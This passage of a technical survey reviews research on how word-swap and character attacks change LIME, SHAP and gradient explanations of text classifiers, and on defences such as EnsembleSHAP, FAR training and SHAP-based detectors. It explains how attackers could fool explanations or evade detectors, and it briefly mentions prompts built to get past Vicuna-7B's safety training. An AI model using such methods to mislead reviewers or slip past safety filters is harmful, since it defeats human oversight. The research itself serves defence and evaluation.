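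They also doubt that counterexamples prove much. An explanation simplifies a model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Anyone who searches long enough should expect to find a counterexample. They would rather know how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. By that standard, a method's average behaviour is more informative than its behaviour on the worst of 50 candidate synonyms.

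### Can a model reach the same label by a different route?

Suppose a filter flags any customer message containing "faulty" or "refund". In the message "faulty kettle, refund please", each of those words has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the customer writes "reimbursement" instead of "refund", the filter still flags the message, but only because of "faulty". The Shapley values become 1 for "faulty" and 0 for "reimbursement". Both explanations are correct, even though they differ a lot and the message's meaning and the filter's output have not changed.

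Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that when ExplainFooler or a similar attack changes an explanation, the reason may be that the model processes the changed text differently. Ordinary adversarial examples show that neural networks can do this even when people see no difference between the two texts. Requiring the model to give both texts the same label does little to rule this out. With two labels, a model that guessed at random would meet that requirement half the time.

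To test whether this happens in practice, they built a model whose reasoning they could observe without an explanation method. An extractor reads the whole text and picks some of its words, and a classifier assigns the label after seeing only those words. If the extractor picks different words, the classifier has to use different words to decide. The extractor picked about 20% of the words in SST-2 film reviews and 40% in MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The model correctly labelled 85.6% of the SST-2 texts and about 66% of the MNLI texts.

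Ju and colleagues then used TextFooler to look for word swaps that kept the label but made the extractor select different words. They measured the similarity between the two selections with an F1 score, counting a synonym as the word it replaced. A score of 1 means the selections are the same.

| Perturbation ratio | SST-2 | MNLI, two test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.43 and 0.52 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.37 and 0.43 |

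For 31.8% of the SST-2 sentences, changing 10% of the words produced a selection that shared no words with the original. Changing 20% raised this to 50.5%. By comparison, two random selections of four words from a 20-word sentence have an average F1 of 0.2 and share no words about 38% of the time. So with 20% of the words changed, the selections were about as different as unrelated ones.

The experiment shows that a model can keep the same label while using different words, but not how often ordinary classifiers do so. This model has to discard most of the text, so a slight change in how the extractor ranks words can make it select a different one. BERT processes every word, so its reliance on each might change more gradually. The extractor also processes the whole sentence before selecting words, so part of the classification may already happen in the extractor. Ju and colleagues report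 no comparison with random swaps. Human raters also found that TextFooler's swaps often change the meaning.

To make step 3 safer, they suggest testing explanation methods on models that resist label attacks and leaving out low-confidence predictions. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that neither would be enough to stop explanations from changing, since integrated gradients (IG) explanations still changed on their adversarially trained BERT and on the consistently confident RoBERTa. In both cases, the model may still have reached the label in a different way. Even an identical output can't rule this out, as the customer-message filter shows.

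In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) turn a similar objection into a general principle. They argue that a measure of explanation quality should not always give a higher score to an explanation that stays the same when the input changes. They work with tabular data, but the principle applies equally to a rank correlation between the explanations of two texts.

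### What does the model's curvature do to gradient explanations?

Geometry helps explain why gradient-based explanations are unstable. Inputs for which a model gives the same output form a contour, like a line of equal height on a map, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a neural network's contours are roughly made of straight pieces with many bends. If a small change moves the input around a bend, the gradient changes direction and so the importance scores change too.

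Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned this into a theorem about two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ with exactly the same output:

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path between the two inputs along the contour, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the contour in the neighbourhood. On a circular contour of radius 10, the curvature is 0.1, and moving a distance of 1 along it turns the gradient by about 6 degrees. On a circle of radius 0.5, the same move turns it by about 115 degrees.

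The theorem requires a smooth network. A network with ReLU components has sharp corners, where the curvature is infinite and the bound does not limit how much the gradient can change. The distance along the contour can also be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two very similar inputs may have very different gradients.

Their experiments show how far an attacker can exploit this with images. They used VGG-16, an image classifier, and attacked 100 images for each of six explanation methods, including IG. The attack slightly changed the pixels of one image until its explanation resembled that of another, so a picture of a dog might get the explanation of a picture of a cat. The label never changed. The network's whole output also stayed nearly the same, which is a much stricter condition, with a median change of about 0.001.

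In these experiments, the plain gradient method correctly reported the slope at the altered image, which really was different. The mistake is to treat the slope at one point as the reason for the decision. Dombrowski and colleagues could recover the original explanation by computing it on a copy of the network with smoothed corners. This suggests that the network's behaviour in the region around the image had changed much less than its slope at the image itself. However, the recovered explanation strictly describes the smoothed copy, not the network that made the decision.

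A word swap, by contrast, jumps from one embedding to another, with no real texts in between. If the jump is long, the gradient can change a lot even when the contours bend gently. Instability under word swaps is therefore weaker evidence of sharp corners than instability under invisible changes to pixels. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly warn that tests based on small changes are hard to apply to text.

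### How far can a word swap move LIME and Shapley scores?

LIME and SHAP don't use slopes, so they need a different analysis. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a bound for methods that remove features and record what happens to the output. For Shapley values of a text with $n$ words, it is

$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f,x')\|_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{n}\; L\; \|x - x'\|_2$$

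where $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the two texts and $\phi$ is the list of scores. The same bound holds for leave-one-out. It rests on these assumptions:

- The model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs.
- The output never exceeds some limit $B$ in size. For a probability, $B$ is 1.
- The method replaces removed words with fixed baseline values, or with values drawn from the data without regard to the remaining words. If it draws values that fit the remaining words, $L$ becomes $L + 2BM$, where $M$ limits how quickly the distribution of those values can change.

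The theorem doesn't list LIME, because LIME's formula depends on its settings. With the default width for text, the weights of the shortened texts range only from about 0.96 to 1. Lin and colleagues show that LIME then comes close to the Banzhaf value, which averages a word's contribution over all subsets of the other words with equal weight. The bound covers the Banzhaf value, and their numerical calculations gave about the same factor for LIME. They leave out regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients) and assume that LIME uses every subset, so the bound doesn't include LIME's sampling noise.

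For images, an attacker can make the distance term $\|x - x'\|_2$ almost zero. For text, it depends on the embeddings of the words involved:

$$\|x - x'\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \|E(w_j) - E(\tilde w_j)\|_2^2}$$

The sum runs over the replaced words, where $w_j$ is the old word and $\tilde w_j$ is the new one. Four swaps of equal size give twice the distance of one. If the tokenizer splits the new word into a different number of pieces, the two texts no longer match token by token and the distance isn't defined.

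For a 36-word text and a swap for which $L$ times the distance is 0.05, the bound is $2 \times 6 \times 0.05 = 0.6$, so a word with a score of 0.5 could apparently lose all of it. A step in the proof gives a tighter limit of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 on the change in any one score. For a single swap, the argument in the previous section halves this to 0.05 for Shapley values. But a 36-word text usually has many words whose scores differ by less than that, and the bound does not guarantee that they stay in the same order. This matters because most attack studies report rankings, not the L2 distance that the bound limits.

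The bound also becomes useless for a probability once $L$ times the distance reaches 1, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Lin and colleagues call their results conservative and note that $L$ is hard to compute for realistic networks. For transformers, a finite $L$ may exist only within a limited range of inputs, because attention multiplies token vectors by each other. A fixed vocabulary provides such a range, but $L$ could still be very large. Lin and colleagues' experiments used tabular data and images, so they don't show how tight the bound is for text.

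Still, the bound implies that if one swap changes an exact Shapley value by 0.3, it must have changed the model's output by at least 0.3 for some subset of the words. The changed value therefore reflects a real change in the model's behaviour, though perhaps only on a fragment that nobody would write. A change in IG scores doesn't justify the same conclusion. In the two-word review from the first section, the IG scores reversed even though the output for every subset changed by at most 0.01.

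Lin and colleagues also illustrate why a stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful. They gradually replaced the trained parameters of a network that predicts wine quality with random ones. A faithful explanation should change completely, and the scores from removal-based methods did. But the scores from integrated gradients (IG) still had a correlation of about 0.5 with the original scores after every parameter was random. This may be because IG multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, which doesn't depend on the network's parameters.

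### When should an explanation change?

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, rely on the safer half of the prediction assumption, which is that if a small edit flips the prediction, the model's reasoning must have changed. A faithful explanation should then change too. They therefore attack the label instead of the explanation and measure how much the explanation changes. They call the average change adversarial sensitivity, and a high value counts in a method's favour. In an explanation attack, where the label stays the same, an equally large change would count against the method.

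They fine-tuned DistilBERT and BERT on SST-2, AG News and a set of tweets labelled for hate speech. They used three label attacks:

- word swaps based on TextFooler
- character edits
- changes to names, places and numbers

An altered text counted only if the model gave it the new label with at least 70% probability. The change in the explanation was measured with Ivankay and colleagues' distance formula, but with Pearson correlation replaced by a version of Kendall's rank correlation that can compare lists with different words. A score of 0 means the same order, 0.5 means no correlation, and 1 means the reverse order.

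The table gives the results for word swaps, with DistilBERT first and BERT second in each cell.

| Explanation method | SST-2 | AG News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.76 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.76 / 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.76 / 0.75 |
| Gradient × input | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.73 |
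| Integrated gradients | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.56 / 0.51 |
| Gradient | 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.16 |

(The standard IG formula already multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline, so "integrated gradients × input" is probably the method that other studies call IG.)

Manna and Sett conclude that LIME, SHAP and the two methods that multiply by the input respond well to a flipped label, while the plain gradient hardly responds. They describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Random scores would average 0.5, much better than the plain gradient.

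The high scores may have a simpler cause. Manna and Sett define a word's score as its importance for the predicted label, and the predicted label is exactly what the attack changes. With two labels, the probability of "negative" is 1 minus the probability of "positive", so every LIME or Shapley score for "negative" is the score for "positive" with its sign reversed. Suppose that the model gives an empty text a probability of 0.5 for "positive", and that an attack changes a three-word review as follows:

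| Word | Original, for "positive" | Altered, for "positive" | Altered, for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Second | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Third | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the label | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The words' ranking as evidence for "positive" does not change. But the explanation of the original text ranks them as evidence for "positive", and the explanation of the altered text ranks them as evidence for "negative", so the ranking reverses and the sensitivity is 1, the highest possible value.

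This would explain why the leading methods score well above 0.5 on the two data sets with two labels, and why they score lower on AG News, which has four. It could also explain the plain gradient's low scores, because reversing the sign has no effect if the program uses absolute values, as it would for a saliency map. Explaining both texts for the same label would remove this problem.

Some of the other results are weak evidence. The models labelled only 52% and 54% of the tweets correctly, little better than guessing between two labels. The attack on names, places and numbers rarely worked. On SST-2 it flipped about 0.4% of DistilBERT's predictions and 0.6% of BERT's, which would be three to five sentences if the test used the 872 validation sentences. Its high scores for LIME and SHAP, between 0.80 and 0.86, therefore mean little.

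### A test that could separate the two causes

A changed explanation would be easier to interpret if researchers also checked how faithful the explanation was for each text. One common check is to delete the words that an attribution ranks highest and measure how far the label's probability falls. If the attribution is right, the fall should be large.

For an explanation attack, the check would test both rankings on both texts. Word-swap attacks replace words without shifting the positions of the others, so the top positions in one text's ranking also identify words in the other text. The invented example below shows how much the probability falls after deleting the words in the top three positions.

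| Text | Top positions from the original explanation | Top positions from the new explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Altered, if the model changed its route | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Altered, if the new explanation is wrong | 0.52 | 0.10 |

If the model relies on different words after the change, each explanation identifies the important words in its own text but not in the other. If the new explanation is wrong, the old ranking still identifies the important words in the altered text better than the new one does. If removing the top words from either ranking lowers the model's score by a similar amount in both texts, that would suggest the words are about equally important and their order means little. For LIME, researchers would need to average over several runs, because sampling noise could otherwise produce any of these patterns.

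Deletion isn't a neutral judge, however. Ju and colleagues compared three explanation methods on a BERT classifier for SST-2 and found that each could come first, depending on how the test altered the text:

- Leave-one-out, which deletes a word, came first when the test deleted the top 20% of words. The average fall in probability was 0.54, compared with 0.48 and 0.47 for the other two methods.
- Marg, which averages over replacements that BERT considers likely, came first when the test replaced the words with BERT's suggestions. Its fall was 0.39, compared with 0.38 and 0.32.
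- HEDGE, which hides words behind padding tokens, came first when the test padded the unimportant words.

When the test deletes only one word, it measures the same thing as leave-one-out, so leave-one-out would always pass. Manna and Sett's results also show how much the result depends on the choice of test. For BERT on SST-2, the plain gradient scored higher than gradient × input when the top words were deleted (0.36 against 0.22), but lower on adversarial sensitivity (0.17 against 0.66).

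Comparing one method's explanations across two texts should reduce this bias, since it affects both results in the same way. Repeating the comparison with deletion, padding and likely replacements would show whether the answer depends on how words are removed. Deleting one word at a time would still miss words that each have the same effect, such as "faulty" and "refund" in the customer message, where deleting either word alone leaves the filter's output unchanged.

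Rawal and colleagues propose a check, AXE, that avoids altered inputs. It measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest can predict the model's output, using other real examples in the data. Applying AXE to text would first require deciding what counts as the same feature in two different sentences.

Sinha and colleagues, Ivankay and colleagues, and Burger and colleagues evaluated their attacks by comparing explanations with each other, and did not run the two-text test. Ju and colleagues' experiment with the extractor comes closer, but it shows only that the words used by one specially built model can change. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full test on an ordinary classifier. It would take little computation, since each pair of texts needs only four extra runs of the model for each number of deleted words, while a single LIME explanation needs hundreds or thousands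 of runs.

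## Could such changes mislead a person, and what protects against them?

A changed explanation does harm only if someone acts on it. The studies of ExplainFooler, TextExplanationFooler (TEF) and XAIFooler measured how far each method moved the explanation's scores, but not whether the new scores changed anyone's decision. The practical risk depends on who would want to change an explanation, what access they have, and how readers respond.

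### Who would gain, and what would they need?

Suppose a classifier flags a post as hate speech, and a moderator sees the flag along with the most important words. An author who can't remove the flag may still gain if the explanation points to harmless words, because the moderator may take the flag for a mistake and overrule it. But the author controls only the text. XAIFooler used 1,500 LIME samples for each altered tweet, so trying 50 versions would take 75,000 runs of the classifier. A platform is unlikely to allow that. The author can apply a replacement list like TEF's without access to the classifier, but can't check whether it worked.

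A loan applicant has less to gain, since a different explanation for the same refusal doesn't change the decision. The new explanation could help if an officer reviews refusals and overrules those with odd reasons. Applicants could also be misled themselves, because someone who rewords an application may get a new reason for the same refusal and then try to fix the wrong thing. Word swaps matter here only if the lender's model takes free text as input as well as figures.

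A vendor under audit has the most access, since it can run the model and the explanation method as often as it likes. It could reword its sample texts until their explanations look acceptable. However, it can also alter the model itself, which would affect the explanations of the auditor's own texts too. Word swaps would mainly interest a vendor that can't change the model, for example because the auditor already has a copy.

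These people need different things from an attack. ExplainFooler, TEF and XAIFooler disrupt an explanation, since they look for large changes in any direction. A vendor would rather steer the explanation towards chosen words, such as "income" instead of "postcode". In the notation of the first section, that means finding

$$\arg\min_{\tilde s}\; d\big[A(\tilde s, F, l),\, A_{\mathrm{target}}\big],$$

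where $A_{\mathrm{target}}$ is the attribution that the attacker wants people to see. Dombrowski and colleagues steered explanations of images in this way, but text offers far fewer small changes to choose from. Suppose that an attacker has 500 altered versions of a 20-word text, and that a new word comes first in 100 of them. If all 19 other words were equally likely to come first, a particular one would do so in only about five versions. A word that the model ignores might never come first.

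### Do misleading explanations raise trust?

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with experts from law and criminal justice. They built a classifier that uses race and gender to label defendants "risky" or "not risky" for bail decisions. The classifier consists of if-then rules, so they could show the experts its rules and ask whether they trusted it.

They then generated a second set of rules as an explanation, which had to imitate the classifier's decisions without mentioning race or gender. The algorithm also favoured features that people expect to see, such as previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

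The experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation than when they saw the classifier's own rules. If that figure compares shares of participants, at most about 10% of those who saw the classifier's own rules trusted it, since 9.8 times a larger share would exceed 100%. The experts' trust depended on whether the rules mentioned race and gender.

Checking the explanation against the classifier's decisions might not have helped. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can match all of a model's decisions and still mislead, because other features can substitute for the forbidden ones. For example, if everyone in one district belongs to the same ethnic group, a rule about the district gives the same decisions as a rule about the group.

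The study shows that people can judge a model by the features an explanation lists. A word-swap attack that removed an objectionable word from the top of an attribution's list might raise trust in the same way. However, the study didn't alter any inputs, and its explanations describe a whole model, whereas an attribution scores the words of one text.

A merely disrupted explanation could instead make a person trust the model less. If "consistently" tops the list of reasons for a medical diagnosis, a doctor has little reason to trust the model. Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023), in *DARE*, make a related distinction between "convincing lies" and unconvincing ones. They consider an unfaithful explanation more dangerous if it looks plausible to experts, who are then less likely to notice that anything is wrong.

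Attack studies compare two explanations, while a moderator normally sees only one. A near-zero correlation between the old and new scores is weak evidence of how the new explanation looks on its own. A direct test could show different groups of moderators either the original or the altered post, with or without its explanation. Comparing how often each group agrees with the flag would separate the effect of the explanation from that of the rewording.

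### A wrong label with a familiar explanation

In *AdvChar*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues study the reverse goal of making the classifier give a wrong label while keeping the explanation much the same. This would suit someone who wants a harmful post to pass as harmless, even if a reviewer checks the explanation.

One attack replaces characters in the most important words with others that look similar. A person still reads the same word, but the model receives an unfamiliar one. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's design, but must be able to query both the classifier and the explanation method. An attacker is unlikely to have that access if the system shows explanations only to its moderators.

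The attack was tested on seven models, including BERT and GPT-2. The datasets were SST-2, AG News and Yahoo Answers, which contains questions in ten categories. The table gives the share of attacks that changed the label, averaged over the seven models.

| Explanation method | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 65% | 53% | 50% |
| Saliency maps | 73% | 69% | 64% |
| LIME | 70% | 75% | 78% |

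The attack typically changed two to four characters per text. Abdukhamidov and colleagues compared explanations using intersection over union (the Jaccard index). On SST-2, the overlap between SHAP explanations before and after the attack was 0.57 to 0.70, depending on the model. For LIME on Yahoo Answers, the overlap reached about 0.80 for several models. TextBugger, an older attack that ignores explanations, had an overlap of only 0.28 to 0.36 on SST-2.

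Calling these explanations "unchanged" is therefore too strong. If the measure compares the five most important words, two explanations that share four of them score 4/6 ≈ 0.67. Two people also compared explanations of randomly chosen texts and found the pairs very similar. This comparison didn't test whether the explanations would mislead anyone who relied on them.

The result seems to conflict with Manna and Sett's high sensitivity scores for LIME and SHAP, but both could be right. A sign reversal may explain those sensitivity scores. With two labels, the reversal leaves the same words with the largest absolute scores, so the overlap would stay high if it ignores signs.

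Checking with a second explanation method might expose the attack. When Abdukhamidov and colleagues used SHAP to explain SST-2 texts altered to fool LIME, the overlap between the SHAP and LIME explanations was only 0.11 to 0.14. But they don't report the overlap on unchanged texts, so the low figures may only reflect ordinary disagreement between the two methods.

They also tested two defences on SST-2, with GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 62% to 79% of the time. Brief training on texts with odd characters reduced this to 24% or 25%. A filter that turns look-alike characters back into ordinary letters reduced it to between 14% and 22%, without retraining. They describe no attack designed to get around either defence, and the filter missed some characters even without one. The filter would not stop synonym swaps, which use ordinary letters.

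### More LIME samples and repeated runs

Some of the change in a LIME explanation is sampling noise, and the simplest protection is to reduce that noise. Averaging ten independent LIME runs cuts the random error by a factor of about 3.2 but takes ten times the computation. With 5,000 samples per run, the classifier has to evaluate 50,000 samples to explain one text.

Rerunning the explanation with fresh samples also removes any noise that the attacker's search selected, but the effect of the new words remains. If a word swap has really changed the model's outputs on the shortened texts, taking more samples only gives a more precise estimate of the new scores.

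Fixing the random seed makes repeated runs identical, so the explanation looks stable, but it doesn't reduce the noise from random sampling. An attacker who knows the seed could also search for a text whose explanation is inaccurate with those particular samples.

The XAIFooler experiments didn't test attacks against averaged explanations. An attacker could average too, but would have to run the explanation method several times for every candidate text. With ten runs per candidate, an attack that took 3 to 9 minutes would take 30 to 90 minutes. The extra time might deter someone who wants to reword thousands of posts, but not someone who wants to reword only one.

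### Training the model for stable attributions

Another approach is to change the model so that its attributions move less. The DARE paper examines this for medical texts:

- 215,063 patient reviews of drugs, with satisfaction ratings from 1 to 10
- 1,852 abstracts of cancer research papers
- discharge summaries from intensive care, with an average length of 2,500 words

DARE measures robustness with the same ratio as the earlier TransformerExplanationAttack, the change in the attribution divided by the change in the text, but adapts the attack to medicine. A language model proposes the replacements. DARE then uses a measure of medical similarity to calculate how far the text has changed, because a general sentence encoder may give a high similarity score to a swap that matters to a doctor.

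Ivankay and colleagues tested two ways to train a more robust model. Adversarial training uses altered texts as extra training examples. FAR training applies the same idea to the attributions, so the model also learns to keep them stable when the text changes. Their example is a review of the antidepressant Zoloft. The reviewer reports "no side effects except sexual dysfunction" and didn't feel "much better or happier". For each model, the attack changed one word of the review, and the model's confidence in the rating stayed at 1.0.

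| Training | Word changed | Cosine similarity of attributions | Medical similarity of texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | happier → anything | −0.32 | 0.99 | 66 |
| Adversarial | happier → stronger | −0.05 | 0.96 | 13 |
| FAR, with IG | sexual → nerve | 0.79 | 0.93 | 1.5 |

The ratios in the last column follow from the two similarities if the cosine is converted to a distance as (1 − cosine)/2 and the medical similarity runs from 0 to 1. As with TransformerExplanationAttack, the texts are so similar that rounding greatly affects the ratios, and the first could be anywhere between 44 and 132.

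In this example, adversarial training helped only a little, which fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that their adversarially trained BERT still had unstable explanations. FAR training helped much more. However, "nerve dysfunction" and "sexual dysfunction" are different side effects, so it's debatable whether the explanation should have stayed so similar. Training that rewards stable attributions could also make them stable when the basis for the model's prediction has changed.

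Both methods require retraining, so only someone who controls the model can use them. FAR training is also likely to be slower because it has to compute attributions. The swaps in the table differ because the attack searched for a new text against each model. This is a better test than reusing old texts, but an attacker who knew about the training might design a different search to defeat it.

### What does EnsembleSHAP guarantee?

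Testing a defence against known attacks can't rule out a stronger attack. In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) instead prove a guarantee that covers every possible choice of replacement words, including choices made by an attacker who knows the defence. It applies to a classifier called a random subspace ensemble, which makes many copies of a text, keeps a random group of $k$ of its $d$ words in each and masks the rest. An ordinary model, called the base model, labels every copy, and the ensemble outputs the majority label.

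The importance score of word $i$ for the label $\hat y$ comes from the same votes:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\big(h(z) = \hat y \,\big|\, i \in z\big)$$

Here $z$ is a random group of words and $h(z)$ is the base model's label for it. The score is the share of votes for $\hat y$ among the groups that contain the word, divided by the length of the text.

For example, "dreadful boring film" has three groups of two words. Suppose the base model labels a group negative only if it contains "dreadful". Both groups with "dreadful" get negative votes, so "dreadful" scores 1/3. "Boring" and "film" each appear in one negative and one positive group, so each scores 1/6. The scores add up to 2/3, the share of negative votes.

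An irrelevant word's score can be nonzero, unlike its Shapley value. But Wang and Jia prove that the scores rank the words in the same order as the ensemble's Shapley values, which would take far longer to compute.

If an attacker flips the ensemble's predicted label by replacing at most $T$ words, a certificate guarantees that at least a certain number of those words appear among the $e$ most important words of the new explanation. For example, in a 20-word review, groups of four words match the 80% masking rate that Wang and Jia use by default. Initially, 80% of the groups vote negative and 20% vote positive, and every word has a score of 0.2/20 = 0.01 for "positive".

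1. To bring about a tie, the attacker has to switch 30% of the groups. One word appears in only 20% of them, so replacing one word can't flip the label. Two words reach about 37% of the groups, so replacing two might.
2. Only groups with a replaced word can change their vote. Switching 30% of the groups adds at least 0.3/4 = 0.075 to the replaced words' combined score for "positive", which rises from 0.02 to at least 0.095.
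3. No word can score more than 1/20 = 0.05, so each of the two replaced words must score at least 0.045.
4. An unchanged word gains only from groups that it shares with a replaced word. These make up about 6% of all groups, so its score rises by at most 0.015, to 0.025.

The two replaced words must therefore be the top two words in the explanation for "positive". In practice, the program estimates the votes from 10,000 random groups, and the certificate holds with 99% confidence.

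There is no fixed limit on the number of replaced words, but the guaranteed share of them falls as $T$ grows. The share rises when the explanation lists more words, though a long list is less useful to a reader.

This protects against attacks like AdvChar, where someone flips the label and hopes the altered words won't stand out in the explanation. It doesn't protect against ExplainFooler, TEF or XAIFooler, which keep the label unchanged. It also doesn't apply to an ordinary BERT classifier without the voting.

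Wang and Jia also tested the explanations on texts that TextFooler had altered. On IMDB, deleting the 10% of words that EnsembleSHAP ranked highest changed the ensemble's label for 98% of the texts, compared with 84.5% for Shapley values and 28% for LIME. However, to save time, they ran the other two methods on the base model rather than on the ensemble being tested.

EnsembleSHAP can also explain why a voting-based filter rejects a prompt to a chatbot. Wang and Jia tested this with the language model Vicuna-7B, hiding harmful requests inside longer prompts designed to get past the model's safety training. For one kind of prompt, 43% of the ten words that EnsembleSHAP ranked highest were key words of the harmful request, compared with 34% for LIME. For another kind, the two methods were almost equal, at 66% and 65%.

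After the votes are collected, computing the explanation takes only about 0.03 seconds. The voting takes most of the computation, because the classifier runs the base model 1,000 times for every text by default, and 10,000 times in the certificate experiments. Each run uses only a fifth of the words, which could reduce accuracy on texts whose meaning depends on connections between distant words.

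### Does combining LIME and SHAP help?

*SHLIME* multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score to defend against altered models like those of Slack and colleagues, which rely on a detector of artificial inputs. LIME works against a poor detector but fails abruptly against a good one, while SHAP gets worse gradually, starting with fairly poor detectors. On the COMPAS criminal records, the combined score's explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually.

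These experiments used detectors built for LIME or SHAP, and the paper acknowledges that a fair comparison would need a detector built for SHLIME. The defence therefore hasn't been tested against an attacker who knows about it. It also takes as much computation as running both methods.

SHLIME wasn't tested on altered texts, but its formula, which multiplies a word's LIME and SHAP scores, suggests that they could cause problems. If a word has a LIME score of 0.6 and a SHAP score of 0.5, the product is 0.30. An attacker who lowers only the LIME score to 0.05 reduces the product to 0.025. Fooling one method may therefore be enough to hide an important word, although pushing a harmless word to the top would usually require raising both scores.

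Multiplying the scores also loses the direction of a word's effect. Scores of −0.3 and −0.2 give a product of 0.06, the same as 0.3 and 0.2, so a word that counts against the label under both methods would look like one that supports it. Shapley values can be negative, although the paper describes SHAP scores as lying between 0 and 1.

### Detecting an altered text from its SHAP scores

Explanations can also help detect altered texts. In *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022) attacked a recurrent network with PWWS, which swaps in synonyms until the label changes. They then computed SHAP scores for the original and altered texts and trained several simple detectors to tell the two apart from those scores alone.

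The best detectors had F1 scores of 0.96 on IMDB, 0.94 on Yelp, 0.91 on AG News and 0.77 on SST-2. An earlier detector, which looks for rare words, scored 0.77 on IMDB and 0.63 on SST-2. On AG News, most altered texts formed their own cluster, whatever their original topic, which explains why simple detectors were enough. Training on about 3,000 to 4,000 examples gave nearly the full benefit.

The detectors did worse on texts from a different data set:

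| Trained on | Tested on IMDB | Tested on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| IMDB | – | 0.56 |
| SST-2 | 0.42 | – |

Half of the texts in each test were altered. If the F1 scores refer to the altered texts, a detector with no skill could score 0.67 by flagging every text, and only the 0.71 score is higher.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in real use, where most texts are unaltered. On AG News, about 90% of the detector's decisions were right. Suppose it catches 90% of altered texts, wrongly flags 10% of the others, and checks 10,000 news items, of which 100 are altered. It would catch 90 of the altered items but raise 990 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 would be right.

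Huber and colleagues didn't test transformers, and they expect attacks that rephrase whole sentences to be harder to detect. They also didn't test an attacker who knows the detector. Such an attacker could run it on every candidate text and discard those it flags.

Attacks that keep the label may be difficult to catch even without this precaution. The detector was trained to recognize the SHAP scores of texts that an attack has pushed into the wrong class. XAIFooler only has to make the explanation differ from the original text's, and the detector has no access to the original. The new explanation could look normal for a text with that label.
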